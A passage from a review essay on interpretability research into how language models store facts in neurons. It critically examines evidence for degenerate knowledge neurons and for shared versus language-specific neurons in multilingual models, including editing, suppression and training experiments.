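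The clustering borrows from persistent homology, a mathematical method for finding structure that does not depend on one choice of scale. A distance threshold $R$ rises from zero, and neurons join a cluster once $R$ exceeds the distance between them. A cluster's persistence is the amount $R$ rises between the cluster forming and becoming part of a larger one. The method keeps clusters whose persistence is more than half of the longest. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 2 apart, $b$ and $c$ are 3 apart, and $d$ is 9 away from its nearest neighbour, $c$. The cluster $\{a, b\}$ forms at 2 and $c$ joins it at 3, so its persistence is 1. The cluster $\{a, b, c\}$ lasts from 3 to 9, so its persistence is 6. The method therefore keeps $\{a, b, c\}$ and drops $\{a, b\}$.

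A final filter checks whether each remaining cluster can support the fact. A cluster becomes a component only if the answer's probability is at least 0.3 when that cluster is active. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.3 because it gave the most consistent results across datasets.

This filter selects only components that each support a fairly high probability, so the fact is expected to survive when some of them are missing. The filter does not require the probability to fall when every component is suppressed, so a large fall would be a finding. It would not be one for the 2023 algorithm, which selected its pairs using both the survival and the fall.

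### Suppressing some components, then all

The team tested the components on TempLAMA, a dataset of dated facts about politicians, athletes, employers and the like. A typical query is "Tom Brady plays for ___". They compared their clustering with three standard clustering methods (K-means, DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering) and with their own 2023 method for finding pairs. The 2024 preprint gives the average falls in probability for GPT-2, and the 2025 version adds a score called the generalized curvature ratio:

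| Method | Fall with some components suppressed, GPT-2 | Fall with all suppressed, GPT-2 | Curvature ratio, GPT-2 | Curvature ratio, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clustering | 9.3% | 55.6% | 26.82 | 11.63 |
| Hierarchical | 20.8% | 30.8% | 8.71 | 10.50 |
| K-means | 34.4% | 38.9% | 6.68 | 6.18 |
| DBSCAN | 23.9% | 34.7% | 6.43 | 4.87 |
| 2023 pair method | −0.8% | 0.9% | 1.68 | 2.98 |

With the new clustering, the answer's probability changes little until the last component is removed, and then drops sharply. This is Chen and colleagues' best evidence for interchangeable sets. In Llama 2, they report average falls of 8.4% before the last component is removed and 49.9% after for facts with five components, but only 2.8% and 15.6% for facts with two.

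The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. Suppressing both neurons of a pair lowered the answer's probability by less than 1% on average in GPT-2, although the original definition required a significant fall. The dataset was different, and the thresholds may have been too. Still, when the team measured its earlier pairs again, suppressing them had almost no effect.

The generalized curvature ratio measures how sudden the final fall is. For a fact with $n$ components, let $\Delta_k$ be the relative fall in probability when the experimenter suppresses $k$ of them. Then

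$$\mathrm{GCR} = \frac{\left| \Delta_n - \mu(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n-1}) \right|}{\sigma(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n-1})}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose the falls for a fact with three components are 8%, 10% and 50%. The first two average 9% with a standard deviation of 1 (by the population formula), so the ratio is 41. If the falls were 4%, 14% and 50%, the average would still be 9%, but the standard deviation would be 5 and the ratio only 8.2. And if they were 30%, 31% and 40%, the ratio would be 19, even though losing a single component already did most of the damage. A high ratio can therefore mean that the early falls were very similar to one another, not that they were small.

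When a fact has two components, there is only one partial fall and no standard deviation to divide by, so Chen and colleagues use the plain difference, $|\Delta_2 - \Delta_1|$, in percentage points. The averages in the table mix these differences with ratios. This changes little for GPT-2, because the new clustering would still average about 23 without the two-component facts, compared with about 10.5 for hierarchical clustering.

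The new clustering's narrow lead over hierarchical clustering in Llama 2, 11.63 to 10.50, is harder to interpret because hierarchical clustering produced only sets of two and three components there. Over those two sizes, the new clustering averages about 15.1. K-means is the fairer comparison because it produced sets of every size from two to eight, and it averaged 6.18. The new clustering does seem better overall, but for facts with two components it scored 12.80, behind K-means (13.30) and hierarchical clustering (15.66).

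The team's significance tests are weaker evidence than they appear. They cover 34,963 facts and give p-values below 0.00001 for every comparison. But TempLAMA has only 4,050 unique facts, many of which recur for several years, so the observations are not independent. With this many observations, even a tiny difference would also be statistically significant. The standardised difference from hierarchical clustering in Llama 2 was 0.13, which is small.

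The preprint's full results also contain average falls above 100%, including 118.1% for K-means in GPT-2. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so some of the calculations or the table must contain an error. For GPT-2 facts with eight components, the new clustering gave a fall of only 1.3%, even with every component suppressed. That entry is blank in the 2025 table.

After a 55.6% fall, the answer still has nearly half its original probability. The definition requires that the model can't express the fact once every component is gone, but the team did not report how often the model's answer changed in this experiment. Neurons outside the set, or attention, may also support the fact. A sudden fall also may not mean that there are separate stores, since a network could respond abruptly to losing many small contributions.

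### Learning new facts

In biology, researchers associate degeneracy with the capacity to adapt, because a system can change one part while another keeps doing the job. Chen and colleagues looked for a similar link in language models. They located the degenerate neurons for TempLAMA's 2018 facts, then trained the models on passages about the corresponding facts for 2019. They replaced the 2019 answers with false ones so that the models could not have learned them already.

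In the first experiment, they trained all the weights and recorded which neurons changed most relative to their original weights. Of the degenerate neurons, 80.34% were among the most changed in GPT-2 and 81.95% in Llama 2. For ordinary knowledge neurons the figures were 60.98% and 51.80%, and for random neurons 3.19% and 0.59%.

Much of this overlap is to be expected, because attribution uses gradients to select neurons that strongly affect an answer, and training uses gradients to change the weights that affect answers. The team replies that its clustering is independent of the later changes because it relies only on the weights from before training, but the attribution step before the clustering is not independent of them. The comparison with ordinary knowledge neurons is stronger evidence, because they came from the same attribution method. The remaining gap of 19 to 30 percentage points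 might reflect degeneracy, or the final filter might have favoured neurons with a stronger effect on the answer.

In the second experiment, the team trained only selected neurons and froze the rest. It then tested the models on the new facts, on reworded versions of them, and on the old facts from 2018. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-2 and Llama 2, in that order:

| Neurons trained | New facts | Reworded new facts | Old facts |
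|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 57.8 / 68.2 | 51.1 / 59.9 | 53.2 / 62.9 |
| Other knowledge neurons | 54.7 / 64.7 | 31.9 / 51.9 | 50.1 / 60.8 |
| Random | 13.2 / 48.0 | 7.9 / 41.0 | 40.9 / 48.0 |
| All | 62.9 / 69.2 | 56.0 / 59.9 | 19.0 / 35.7 |

When only the degenerate neurons were trained, the models learned new facts almost as well as with full training and retained far more old ones. But freezing most of the network tends to protect old knowledge whichever neurons are trained. Both models retained more old facts than after full training even when the trained neurons were chosen at random. Training the degenerate neurons beat training other knowledge neurons by only two to four points on new and old facts. The margin was much larger on reworded facts, especially in GPT-2, which suggests that the models learned something less tied to particular wordings.

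This makes the degenerate neurons a good place to write new facts, but it doesn't show where the model stored the old ones. Llama 2 learned 48% of the new facts when the team trained randomly chosen neurons, which presumably had no special connection to those facts beforehand. The team also didn't train one component while leaving its alternatives unchanged, which would have tested whether the alternatives still held the old answer.

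### Typing errors

Biologists also link degeneracy to robustness, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the neurons help a model cope with faulty queries. They first trained the models until they knew the facts, then altered each query by replacing part of it with a special symbol, inserting a symbol, or deleting part of it. These changes stand in for typing errors, although they are cruder than a misspelling such as "Frnace".

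With no neurons suppressed, the errors lowered the answer's probability only slightly. When the team suppressed the degenerate neurons, by zeroing either their activations or their connection weights, the answer's probability was roughly 30% to 50% lower for the faulty query than for the clean one. Suppressing other knowledge neurons had a smaller effect. The team also doubled the degenerate neurons' activations or weights on faulty queries that the models had got wrong. This corrected some answers, and the improvement was about twice as large as with other knowledge neurons. They note that this part of the experiment used relatively few queries.

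These results fit the idea that a fact carried by several neuron sets is harder to disrupt, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Suppressing the degenerate neurons weakens the answer even on the clean query, and a weaker answer may be easier to disrupt. A more direct test, which the team did not report, would compare facts within one model to see whether those carried by more neuron sets survive more errors.

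The 2024 preprint made the broader claim that larger models have more degeneracy. Chen and colleagues based this on two models, which is too few to establish a correlation, and inferred each model's degeneracy from how well it performed on the tasks that used degenerate neurons. The smaller model, GPT-2, scores higher than Llama 2 on the later curvature ratio. The 2025 version does not include the claim about model size.

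### Whether the sets also serve other facts

Interchangeable sets of neurons count as degenerate, not just redundant, only if they also have different functions elsewhere. In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues write only that each set "may" store further facts. In the 2025 version, they state more firmly that each component can store different additional facts, and illustrate this with one component that also stores the capital of China and another the capital of the United States.

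Neither paper tests it. The example of the two capitals is an illustration, and none of the experiments suppresses one component of a fact and measures which other facts the model recalls less well. The 2023 paper used a comparison with unrelated facts only to evaluate how well the method locates ordinary knowledge neurons.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ both support the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. An experimenter would suppress $A$, confirm that the model still answers "Dublin", and look for other facts it now gets wrong. Suppressing $B$ should also leave "Dublin" intact but damage a different group of facts. If suppressing either one damaged no other facts, the components would look like simple backups for each other.

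The components probably have other functions, since Dai and colleagues found that the neurons for different facts overlap. But a neuron's other function might be to promote city names or complete a common phrase, not to store a second fact. The fact-checking, training and typing-error results don't establish degeneracy either, because identical copies could produce all of them. Degeneracy is therefore still a hypothesis about these neurons, and the experiments so far support only the claim it shares with redundancy, that several neuron sets can each carry the same fact.

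### Evidence from other groups

No one outside the team appears to have replicated these results, as searches for replications find only the team's own papers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports contrary evidence from an independent test of ordinary knowledge neurons, in which zeroing them raised the correct answer's probability. There is, however, related work that used different methods.

The closest study is *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). It transfers internal states from one run of a model to another to trace the sequences of layers through which the model works out a property of an entity. Each sequence involves several necessary steps and often skips layers, and a model can have several equivalent sequences for the same fact. The study therefore rejects the view that facts are entries in particular feed-forward layers. Because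 these sequences consist of layers, not sets of neurons, the study supports the general idea that a model can hold a fact in several ways, but it doesn't confirm the components that Chen's team identified.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) located the parts of a model that encode a fact for one task, removed them, and measured the effect on the same fact in another task. The results indicate that models organise facts partly by task format. This gives a model more than one encoding of a fact, but the encodings are not necessarily interchangeable, since one that works only for multiple-choice questions could not answer a fill-in-the-blank query. Chen's team makes the stronger claim that several neuron sets can answer the same query.

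A method can also find different parts for the same job simply because several work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied circuits, which are groups of model components that together carry out a task. When the inputs were varied, the search algorithm found different circuits that looked specialised but turned out to be interchangeable. This suggests that a search for knowledge neurons may return only one of several possible lists. Finding two different lists is therefore not enough to show that the model uses them for different purposes.

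*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* shows that an experimenter can activate additional routes to a fact, but leaves open whether the model uses them in normal operation or whether some are leftovers from training. Even an unused route could matter to someone trying to delete a fact, because it might supply the old answer once the main route is gone.

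## The case that languages share the neurons for a fact

A model could have several sets of neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and still use the same sets in every language. The fact is the same whether the question comes in English or Chinese, so a model could save capacity by storing it once for all languages and handling each language's words separately. On this view, queries in any language activate a common core of neurons for the fact.

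A core of neurons shared across languages would fit the hypothesis that a fact is stored in a single location. That hypothesis predicts that the neurons found with a query in one language matter about as much in another.

### Intersecting the neurons of two languages

In the 2023 paper that introduced degenerate neurons, Chen and colleagues looked for such a core, whose members they call language-independent knowledge neurons. They start with queries for one fact in several languages and score the neurons on each query separately, using their variant of integrated gradients.

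The scores can be much higher in one language than in another, so a single threshold would not work. The team instead ties each language's threshold to its highest score. For language $k$, the threshold is

$$T_k = \tau_k \times \max_i \mathrm{Attr}_k(w_i)$$

where $\mathrm{Attr}_k(w_i)$ is the score of neuron $w_i$ and $\tau_k$ is a scaling factor chosen for that language. The neurons above $T_k$ form the set $N_k$, and the language-independent neurons are those that appear in every set:

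$$L = N_1 \cap N_2 \cap \dots \cap N_K$$

Suppose the highest score is 0.10 in English and 0.02 in Chinese, and both scaling factors are 0.3. The thresholds are then 0.03 and 0.006. A neuron that scores 0.04 in English and 0.01 in Chinese passes both, although a common threshold of 0.03 would have excluded every neuron in Chinese.

The size of the intersection depends on the scaling factors, which the paper does not give. High thresholds could leave no shared neurons, while low ones would admit neurons that contribute a little to almost any answer. Finding some shared neurons is therefore weak evidence until an experiment shows what they do.

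Chen and colleagues tested multilingual BERT and mGPT on mLAMA in only English and Chinese, so "language-independent" here means found in both of those languages. In multilingual BERT, the knowledge neurons for each language were mostly in the final layers, while in mGPT they were in the early, middle and final layers. The shared neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers of both models. The team suggests that facts independent of language are high-level features, which a model can encode only in layers near its output.

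It is surprising to find shared neurons in the last layer, because a neuron there adds its vector almost directly to the scores of the output words, and "Dublin" and its Chinese name are different words. To help in both languages, the neuron would have to raise the scores of both names or lower those of their competitors. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* cites earlier work that found neurons specific to one language mostly in the first and last few layers. The shared neurons might therefore do something more general than store a fact, such as raise the scores of place names in any script.

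### Suppressing and doubling the shared neurons

Chen and colleagues describe their main test as cross-lingual knowledge editing, but they did not write a new answer into the model. They suppressed or enhanced the shared neurons and compared the change in the correct answer's probability with the change for an unrelated fact. Their success rate adds the ratios for the two interventions:

$$SR = \frac{\Delta P_{\text{target}}}{\Delta P_{\text{unrelated}}}\ (\text{suppression}) \;+\; \frac{\Delta P_{\text{target}}}{\Delta P_{\text{unrelated}}}\ (\text{enhancement})$$

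If suppression changes the target fact three times as much as the unrelated one, and doubling changes it twice as much, the success rate is 5. Neurons that affect both facts equally would give a rate of 2. The team left out facts with extremely large changes, reasoning that the model had not mastered them, but did not state the cutoff.

The team compared the shared neurons with two alternatives. One was to intervene on the neurons found in the other language, for example on the Chinese neurons while querying in English. The other was to intervene on both languages' neurons in sequence. The last column of the table comes from the team's separate localisation test, which used the same measure on each language's own neurons:

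| Query language and model | Shared neurons | Other language's neurons | Both languages in sequence | Own neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, multilingual BERT | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 | 4.035 |
| English, mGPT | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 | 5.603 |
| Chinese, multilingual BERT | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 | 10.285 |
| Chinese, mGPT | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 | 7.859 |

The shared neurons beat the other language's neurons in all four settings, by 213% for multilingual BERT and 277% for mGPT in Chinese, but by only 10% and 6% in English.

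Sequential intervention scored lower than the shared neurons in Chinese, and the team suggests that several edits in a row may confuse the model. But in English it scored 61% higher with multilingual BERT and 69% higher with mGPT, which the team does not discuss. Confusion is also unlikely to explain the suppression results, since zeroing two sets one after the other has the same result as zeroing them together. The combined set includes all the shared neurons, so its lower score in Chinese more likely means that the additional neurons also affected unrelated facts.

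The Chinese results are the paper's best evidence for a common core. In mGPT, the shared neurons scored higher than the full set of Chinese neurons. In English, the shared neurons' scores were close to 2, so by this measure they mattered little more to the target fact than to an unrelated one. The shared neurons for a given fact are the same in both languages, so if they served both equally, they should not be so much more selective in one. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a language's own neurons also scored higher in Chinese than in English. The ratio becomes very large when the model's response to the unrelated fact barely changes, and the paper doesn't report the changes for the target and unrelated facts separately.

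The other language's neurons scored between 2.14 and 2.40 throughout. These sets contain the shared neurons, so the remaining neurons must have diluted the effect, either by disturbing unrelated facts or by weakening the effect on the target. At most, the result is consistent with a small overlap that matters, while much of each set does not transfer to the other language. It is not consistent with the English and Chinese neurons for a fact being largely the same.

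### More languages and several wordings

In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the search to seven languages, and they now call the neurons language-agnostic. The paper's six authors include all five from the 2023 paper, so its results don't independently confirm the earlier finding.

Cao and colleagues criticise the old method for using only one query per fact in each language, because the neurons it found might depend on the wording of that query. To address this, they built Rephrased Multilingual LAMA (RML-LAMA), a dataset of 7,849 facts across eight relations, with about 172,000 queries in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Finnish and Hungarian. Each fact has about three wordings in most languages and four in English.

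The group generated the new wordings with Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic. For each fact, it gave the model an English template, an English rewording and the existing template in the target language. When the results were poor, the group explained what to correct and had the model try again.

The group's new method for finding neurons is called Multilingual Integrated Gradients with Uncertainty Estimation (MATRICE). It favours neurons whose scores are both high and consistent. Within a language, it scores each neuron on every wording and combines the mean $\mu$ with the standard deviation $\sigma$:

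$$s = \alpha_1\, \mu_{\text{wordings}} - \alpha_2\, \sigma_{\text{wordings}}$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are adjustable weights. With both weights set to 1, a neuron that scores 0.06 on each of three wordings keeps its 0.06. A neuron that scores 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01 has the same mean but drops to about 0.015. MATRICE then rescales the results and combines them across languages in the same way:

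$$S = \beta_1\, \mu_{\text{languages}} - \beta_2\, \sigma_{\text{languages}}$$

A fact's language-agnostic neurons are those whose $S$ exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest $S$ for that fact. This is looser than an intersection, because a neuron can fall below the threshold in one language and still qualify if it scores high enough in the others.

As printed, the rescaling step discards each neuron's overall importance, because it sets the neuron's lowest-scoring language to 0 and its highest to 1. With the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both set to 1, a neuron that scores 0.010 in six languages and 0.011 in the seventh gets $S = -0.21$, while one that scores 0.010 in six languages and 0 in the seventh gets 0.51. The formula would therefore rank the second neuron higher, even though only the first scores above 0 in every language. The group may have meant to rescale across the neurons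 within each language, which would avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't say so.

### Results in seven languages

Cao and colleagues applied MATRICE to multilingual BERT, mGPT, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The last few layers again had a high proportion of the shared neurons. The three left-to-right models also had some in their early and middle layers, while in multilingual BERT the proportion rose with depth.

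The group then suppressed the MATRICE neurons or doubled their activations, and compared the effect with doing the same to the neurons from its older intersection method and to a random set the same size as MATRICE's. Suppressing the MATRICE neurons consistently lowered the correct answer's probability and doubling their activations consistently raised it, usually by more than with the other sets, though random neurons occasionally had a larger effect. Unlike the 2023 test, this one measured only the effect on the target fact, so it can't show whether the effect was specific to that fact.

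The comparison with the older method is also uneven. Cao and colleagues note that an intersection shrinks as the number of languages grows, so the older method had fewer neurons to change. MATRICE's larger effect therefore doesn't mean that it located the neurons more precisely.

The group's ablation study, which removed one part of the method at a time, complicates that explanation. When they kept the several wordings but went back to intersecting the languages' sets, the neurons had 91% to 94% of the full method's effect, depending on the model. When they used a single wording, the neurons had 83% to 87% of it. Using several wordings therefore accounted for most of the improvement they could attribute to either part, and a plain intersection across seven languages still worked fairly well.

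Cao and colleagues also erased facts by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. The table gives the averages over the seven languages, in percent. They define success as the model giving the edited answer, but an erased fact has no new answer. The score is therefore presumably the percentage of facts that the model stops giving correctly.

| Model | Success, MATRICE | Success, intersection | Success, random | Unrelated answers unchanged, MATRICE | Unrelated answers unchanged, random |
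|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 57.1 | 42.0 | 34.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Multilingual BERT | 48.7 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |

The success scores seem to favour a common core, because erasing the MATRICE neurons affected the target facts in all seven languages. But the erasure also left fewer than 11% of unrelated answers unchanged. Taken at face value, it changed about 90% of unrelated answers in Llama 3, a larger share than the 68% of target facts it removed. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the relatively large number of neurons that must be edited to succeed in many languages. If so, the neurons are neither a small set nor specific to one fact.

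Another oddity involves a second experiment, in which the group wrote new answers into the models. For three of the four models, the older intersection method had the same average success score to two decimal places in both experiments, although its scores for individual languages differed. That is unlikely to happen by chance, and the paper does not comment on it.

### Facts a model knows in only some languages

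Cao and colleagues' most suggestive experiment tested facts that a model gives in one language but not in another. Asked what Istanbul Airport is named after, Llama 3 answered correctly in English but not in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese or Korean. After the researchers doubled the activations of the fact's language-agnostic neurons, the model answered correctly in all five languages.

They repeated this with many queries that the models had got wrong in those four languages. On queries about membership of organisations, doubling the MATRICE neurons corrected 45% of Llama 3's wrong answers in Finnish, compared with 28% for neurons from the intersection method. Doubling random neurons corrected fewer. This result would be expected if the languages shared a common core and the fact were present, but the Finnish query activated it too weakly.

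However, the group located the neurons by finding which ones raised the probability of the correct answer, so doubling them should push the model towards that answer whether or not they hold the fact. A neuron that makes "Istanbul" more likely in any sentence about Turkey could also have corrected the airport question. A stronger test would locate the neurons using only English and then double them during the Finnish query.

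The group also trained models on new facts while changing only the weights of the language-agnostic neurons. In English, Llama 3 learned 98% of the new facts and kept 86% of the old ones. When all the weights were trainable, it learned 100% but kept only 75%. In Korean, training only the language-agnostic neurons led it to learn 44% of the new facts and keep 39% of the old ones. The paper does not specify the language of the training data. If the group trained in English, much of the new knowledge did not carry over to Korean. If it trained separately in each language, the experiment did not test whether a fact learned in one language becomes available in another.

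### Neurons active in both languages

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), at Beijing Jiaotong University and Tencent, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*. They looked at how often neurons were active, without measuring whether the neurons contributed to the answer. They took 3,000 sentences for each of ParaRel's 34 relations, about 100,000 in all, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. They then counted how often each neuron had a positive activation in each language and kept those with the highest counts, using a threshold of 90% of the highest count in the layer for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Qwen2 7B.

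Neurons that passed in both languages count as language-agnostic factual neurons. They were most common in the middle layers and the last layer. The middle-layer peak was at layer 12 of 32 in Llama and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) also found that the proportion of neurons shared between languages rises in the middle layers, though it studied neurons associated with concepts rather than facts.

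The Chinese Academy group had instead found its shared neurons mainly at the end of the network. The methods may explain the difference. Attribution finds neurons that affect the answer, and late neurons affect it most directly, whereas activation counts also pick up neurons that process the question.

The count doesn't show that the two languages share neurons for any particular fact. Zhang and colleagues pooled all the relations, so a neuron was counted only if it was active across many facts. They did not compare the factual sentences with other text, so the count could include neurons that are active on almost any sentence.

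They did look for the shared neurons of individual facts as part of an editing method, using 30 paraphrases in each language and a much lower threshold. In Llama, their preferred setting selected an average of 9,738 neurons in each edited layer, or 67.9% of the layer. Dai and colleagues had found an average of about four neurons per fact in all of BERT. A set that covers most of a layer will almost inevitably overlap between languages, and it doesn't support the idea that a fact has a small core of shared neurons.

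### Overlap by relation

In *Language Representation Projection*, Xu, Li and Xiong (2023) of Tianjin University provide independent evidence from attribution. They wanted to help models that could recall a fact in English use it in other languages. For each language, they computed an average vector at each layer from a large sample of sentences. During a Chinese query, they subtracted the Chinese average at one layer and added the English one, which moved the model's internal state towards English. They reversed the shift at a later layer so that the model would still answer in Chinese.

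Across the non-English languages in mLAMA, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 20.6% in multilingual BERT and from 18.0% to 21.7% in a small version of the multilingual model BLOOM. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried different pairs of layers for each language and reported the best. The larger gain in BLOOM still suggests that a model queried in one language can fail to retrieve a fact that it could retrieve from a more English-like state.

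Xu and colleagues then compared knowledge neurons for Chinese and English in multilingual BERT. They used Dai and colleagues' attribution method but kept 20 neurons per layer for each relation. The overlap between languages was 17.9% for the same relation and 11.5% for different relations. They took the gap as a sign that language-independent knowledge neurons exist.

If the overlap rate is the share of each set of 20, these figures correspond to about 3.6 and 2.3 shared neurons per layer. Two random sets of 20 from a layer of 3,072 would share about 0.13 on average, so the overlap is far above chance. But unrelated relations have nearly two-thirds as much overlap, and the remainder concerns relations such as "is the capital of", not individual facts such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Shifting Chinese towards English increased the overlap only slightly, to 18.5% for the same relation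 and 11.9% for different ones.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* gives more direct support for sharing at this level. It identified the 3,000 neurons in Llama 2 that were most active on prompts about each of 12 relations. Switching them off lowered accuracy for most relations, even on facts about people and places not used in the search. Some of these neurons also transferred across languages. Languages can therefore share neurons that help a model recognise a question about capitals, even if the link between Ireland and Dublin is stored elsewhere.

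### Training and the amount of sharing

The amount of sharing may also depend on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters on English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese, varying only the tokenizer. One tokenizer divided its 64,000 vocabulary entries among 419 languages, while another used the same number for the five languages in the study.

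Von Rad and colleagues measured sharing by first finding a fact's neurons in each language with the attribution method from the 2023 Chinese Academy paper. They then zeroed the top 100 from one language and compared the damage in the other language with the damage from zeroing that other language's own neurons. They corrected both measurements for the effect of zeroing a different fact's neurons. They used only facts whose answers were spelled differently in the two languages, so a shared word such as "Paris" could not account for the result.

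Languages shared more of a fact's neurons when the tokenizer gave them more of the vocabulary. This is better evidence for sharing than a simple overlap count because it comes from an independent group and accounts for general damage. Two models trained on the same text can therefore differ in how much their languages share a fact's neurons.

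## The case that languages keep partly separate copies of a fact

A multilingual model learns from text in many languages, and much of that text repeats the same facts. The model could learn from English text that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and learn it again from Chinese text without connecting the two. It would then hold two copies of the fact, and damage to one would leave the other intact. If a fact appeared in only one language's text, the model would have only one copy and might fail to recall it when asked in another language.

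Supporters of this view often cite "language-specific" neurons, but the term has two meanings. It can refer to a neuron that is active mainly on text in one language, whatever the topic, or to a knowledge neuron that matters for a fact in one language but not in another. Only the second kind bears directly on whether a model has separate copies of a fact. A neuron that is active on all French text might help the model choose French word endings without helping it recall any particular fact.

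### Neurons that respond to one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed a measure that several later studies adopted, called language activation probability entropy. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. If $p_k$ is that proportion for language $k$, the measure is

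$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The entropy $H$ is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 64% of French tokens, 8% of English tokens and 8% of Chinese tokens. Its values of $q$ are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and its entropy is 0.64. A neuron that is active on half the tokens in each language has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages.

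Entropy depends only on the proportions between languages, so a neuron that is active on only 0.64%, 0.08% and 0.08% of tokens also has an entropy of 0.64. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept those that were active often enough in at least one language. In Llama 2 70B, the cutoff was 51.5% of tokens, so the first neuron in the example would pass and this one would not. The result also depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that responds to all Romance languages will look specific to French if French is the only Romance language included.

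In Llama 2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons. The second layer had around 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a common representation and the late layers convert it back into words. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) gives this some support. It reports neurons that move a model's internal state between language-specific regions and a shared one, although only some of these neurons are themselves language-specific.

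### What these neurons control

When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language, the model became worse at that language. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating of Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effects were less specific to one language when the languages were related. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating of Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.29, and zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered it only slightly further, to 2.01.

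One example suggests that the damage mainly affected the form of the answers. The researchers asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to imagine standing on the summit of Mount Everest. Without its Simplified Chinese neurons, the model answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English, but it still described a climber on the summit.

The same neurons can change the language of the output. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the share of answers in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. They also got the model to answer a Spanish question in Chinese by switching off the Spanish neurons and activating the Chinese ones. These neurons seem to help a model read and write a language, and Tang and colleagues assume that general knowledge lies elsewhere.

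If language-specific neurons also held knowledge that a model used in their language, activating them might improve its answers in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in languages such as Hindi and Vietnamese while setting the test language's neurons to typical or high values. This did not consistently improve performance. Training only the language-specific neurons did not help either, and gave results similar to training randomly chosen ones.

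Mondal and colleagues also conclude that zeroing the neurons does little harm to task performance. This holds for their test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. But on XQuAD, a question-answering test, zeroing the neurons selected by entropy lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 9 to 33 points. In Mistral Nemo, for example, the Chinese score fell from 47% to 14%. XQuAD gives the model a passage that contains the answer, so these falls do not show that the model lost stored facts. It may instead have become worse at reading the passage or writing the answer.

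The paper's second selection method set the threshold at a high percentile of each neuron's activation instead of at zero, and it picked out largely different neurons. Zeroing these neurons barely changed most XQuAD scores. Which neurons count as a model's "Chinese neurons" therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

### Counting them before and after training

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, used the entropy measure to study how training changes a model. Jonathan von Rad also led the tokenizer study, but this one compares ways of training models to answer factual questions consistently. Its dataset contains 58,807 facts in 12 languages. One of the methods was a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answered the same question in all 12 languages. It earned a reward for each correct answer and a bonus if every answer was correct.

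In OLMo 2 7B, this training increased the number of English-specific neurons from 1,671 to 2,310 and the number of Chinese-specific neurons from 86 to 102. The number for Bengali fell from 424 to 271, and the number for Swahili fell from 337 to 232. Ordinary training on correct answers hardly changed the counts. The researchers interpret the shift as a sign that the model now specialises less by language and shares more between languages.

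The counts alone can't show that specialisation has decreased overall, because the method always selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. The total stays the same however specialised the model becomes, and only the division of the selected neurons among languages can change. The researchers did not intervene on the neurons, and they describe this evidence as correlational.

Even so, the counts fit poorly with the idea that language-specific neurons hold a language's facts. Average accuracy on *PolyFact* questions in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili rose by 1.4 percentage points, although Bengali and Swahili had lost about a third of their language-specific neurons. Such counts are also hard to compare between studies. Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and 5,153 for Chinese in Llama 2 70B, the opposite of the pattern in OLMo, although both models learned mainly from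 English. The studies also used different rules to assign neurons to languages.

### Independent, shared and transferred facts

Better evidence for separate copies comes from comparing the neurons for one fact in several languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, did this with multilingual BERT and the queries in mLAMA. They distinguish three ways in which a model can hold a fact:

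| Kind of fact | Active neurons in the two languages | Evidence in the language's own Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Mostly different | Not part of the test |
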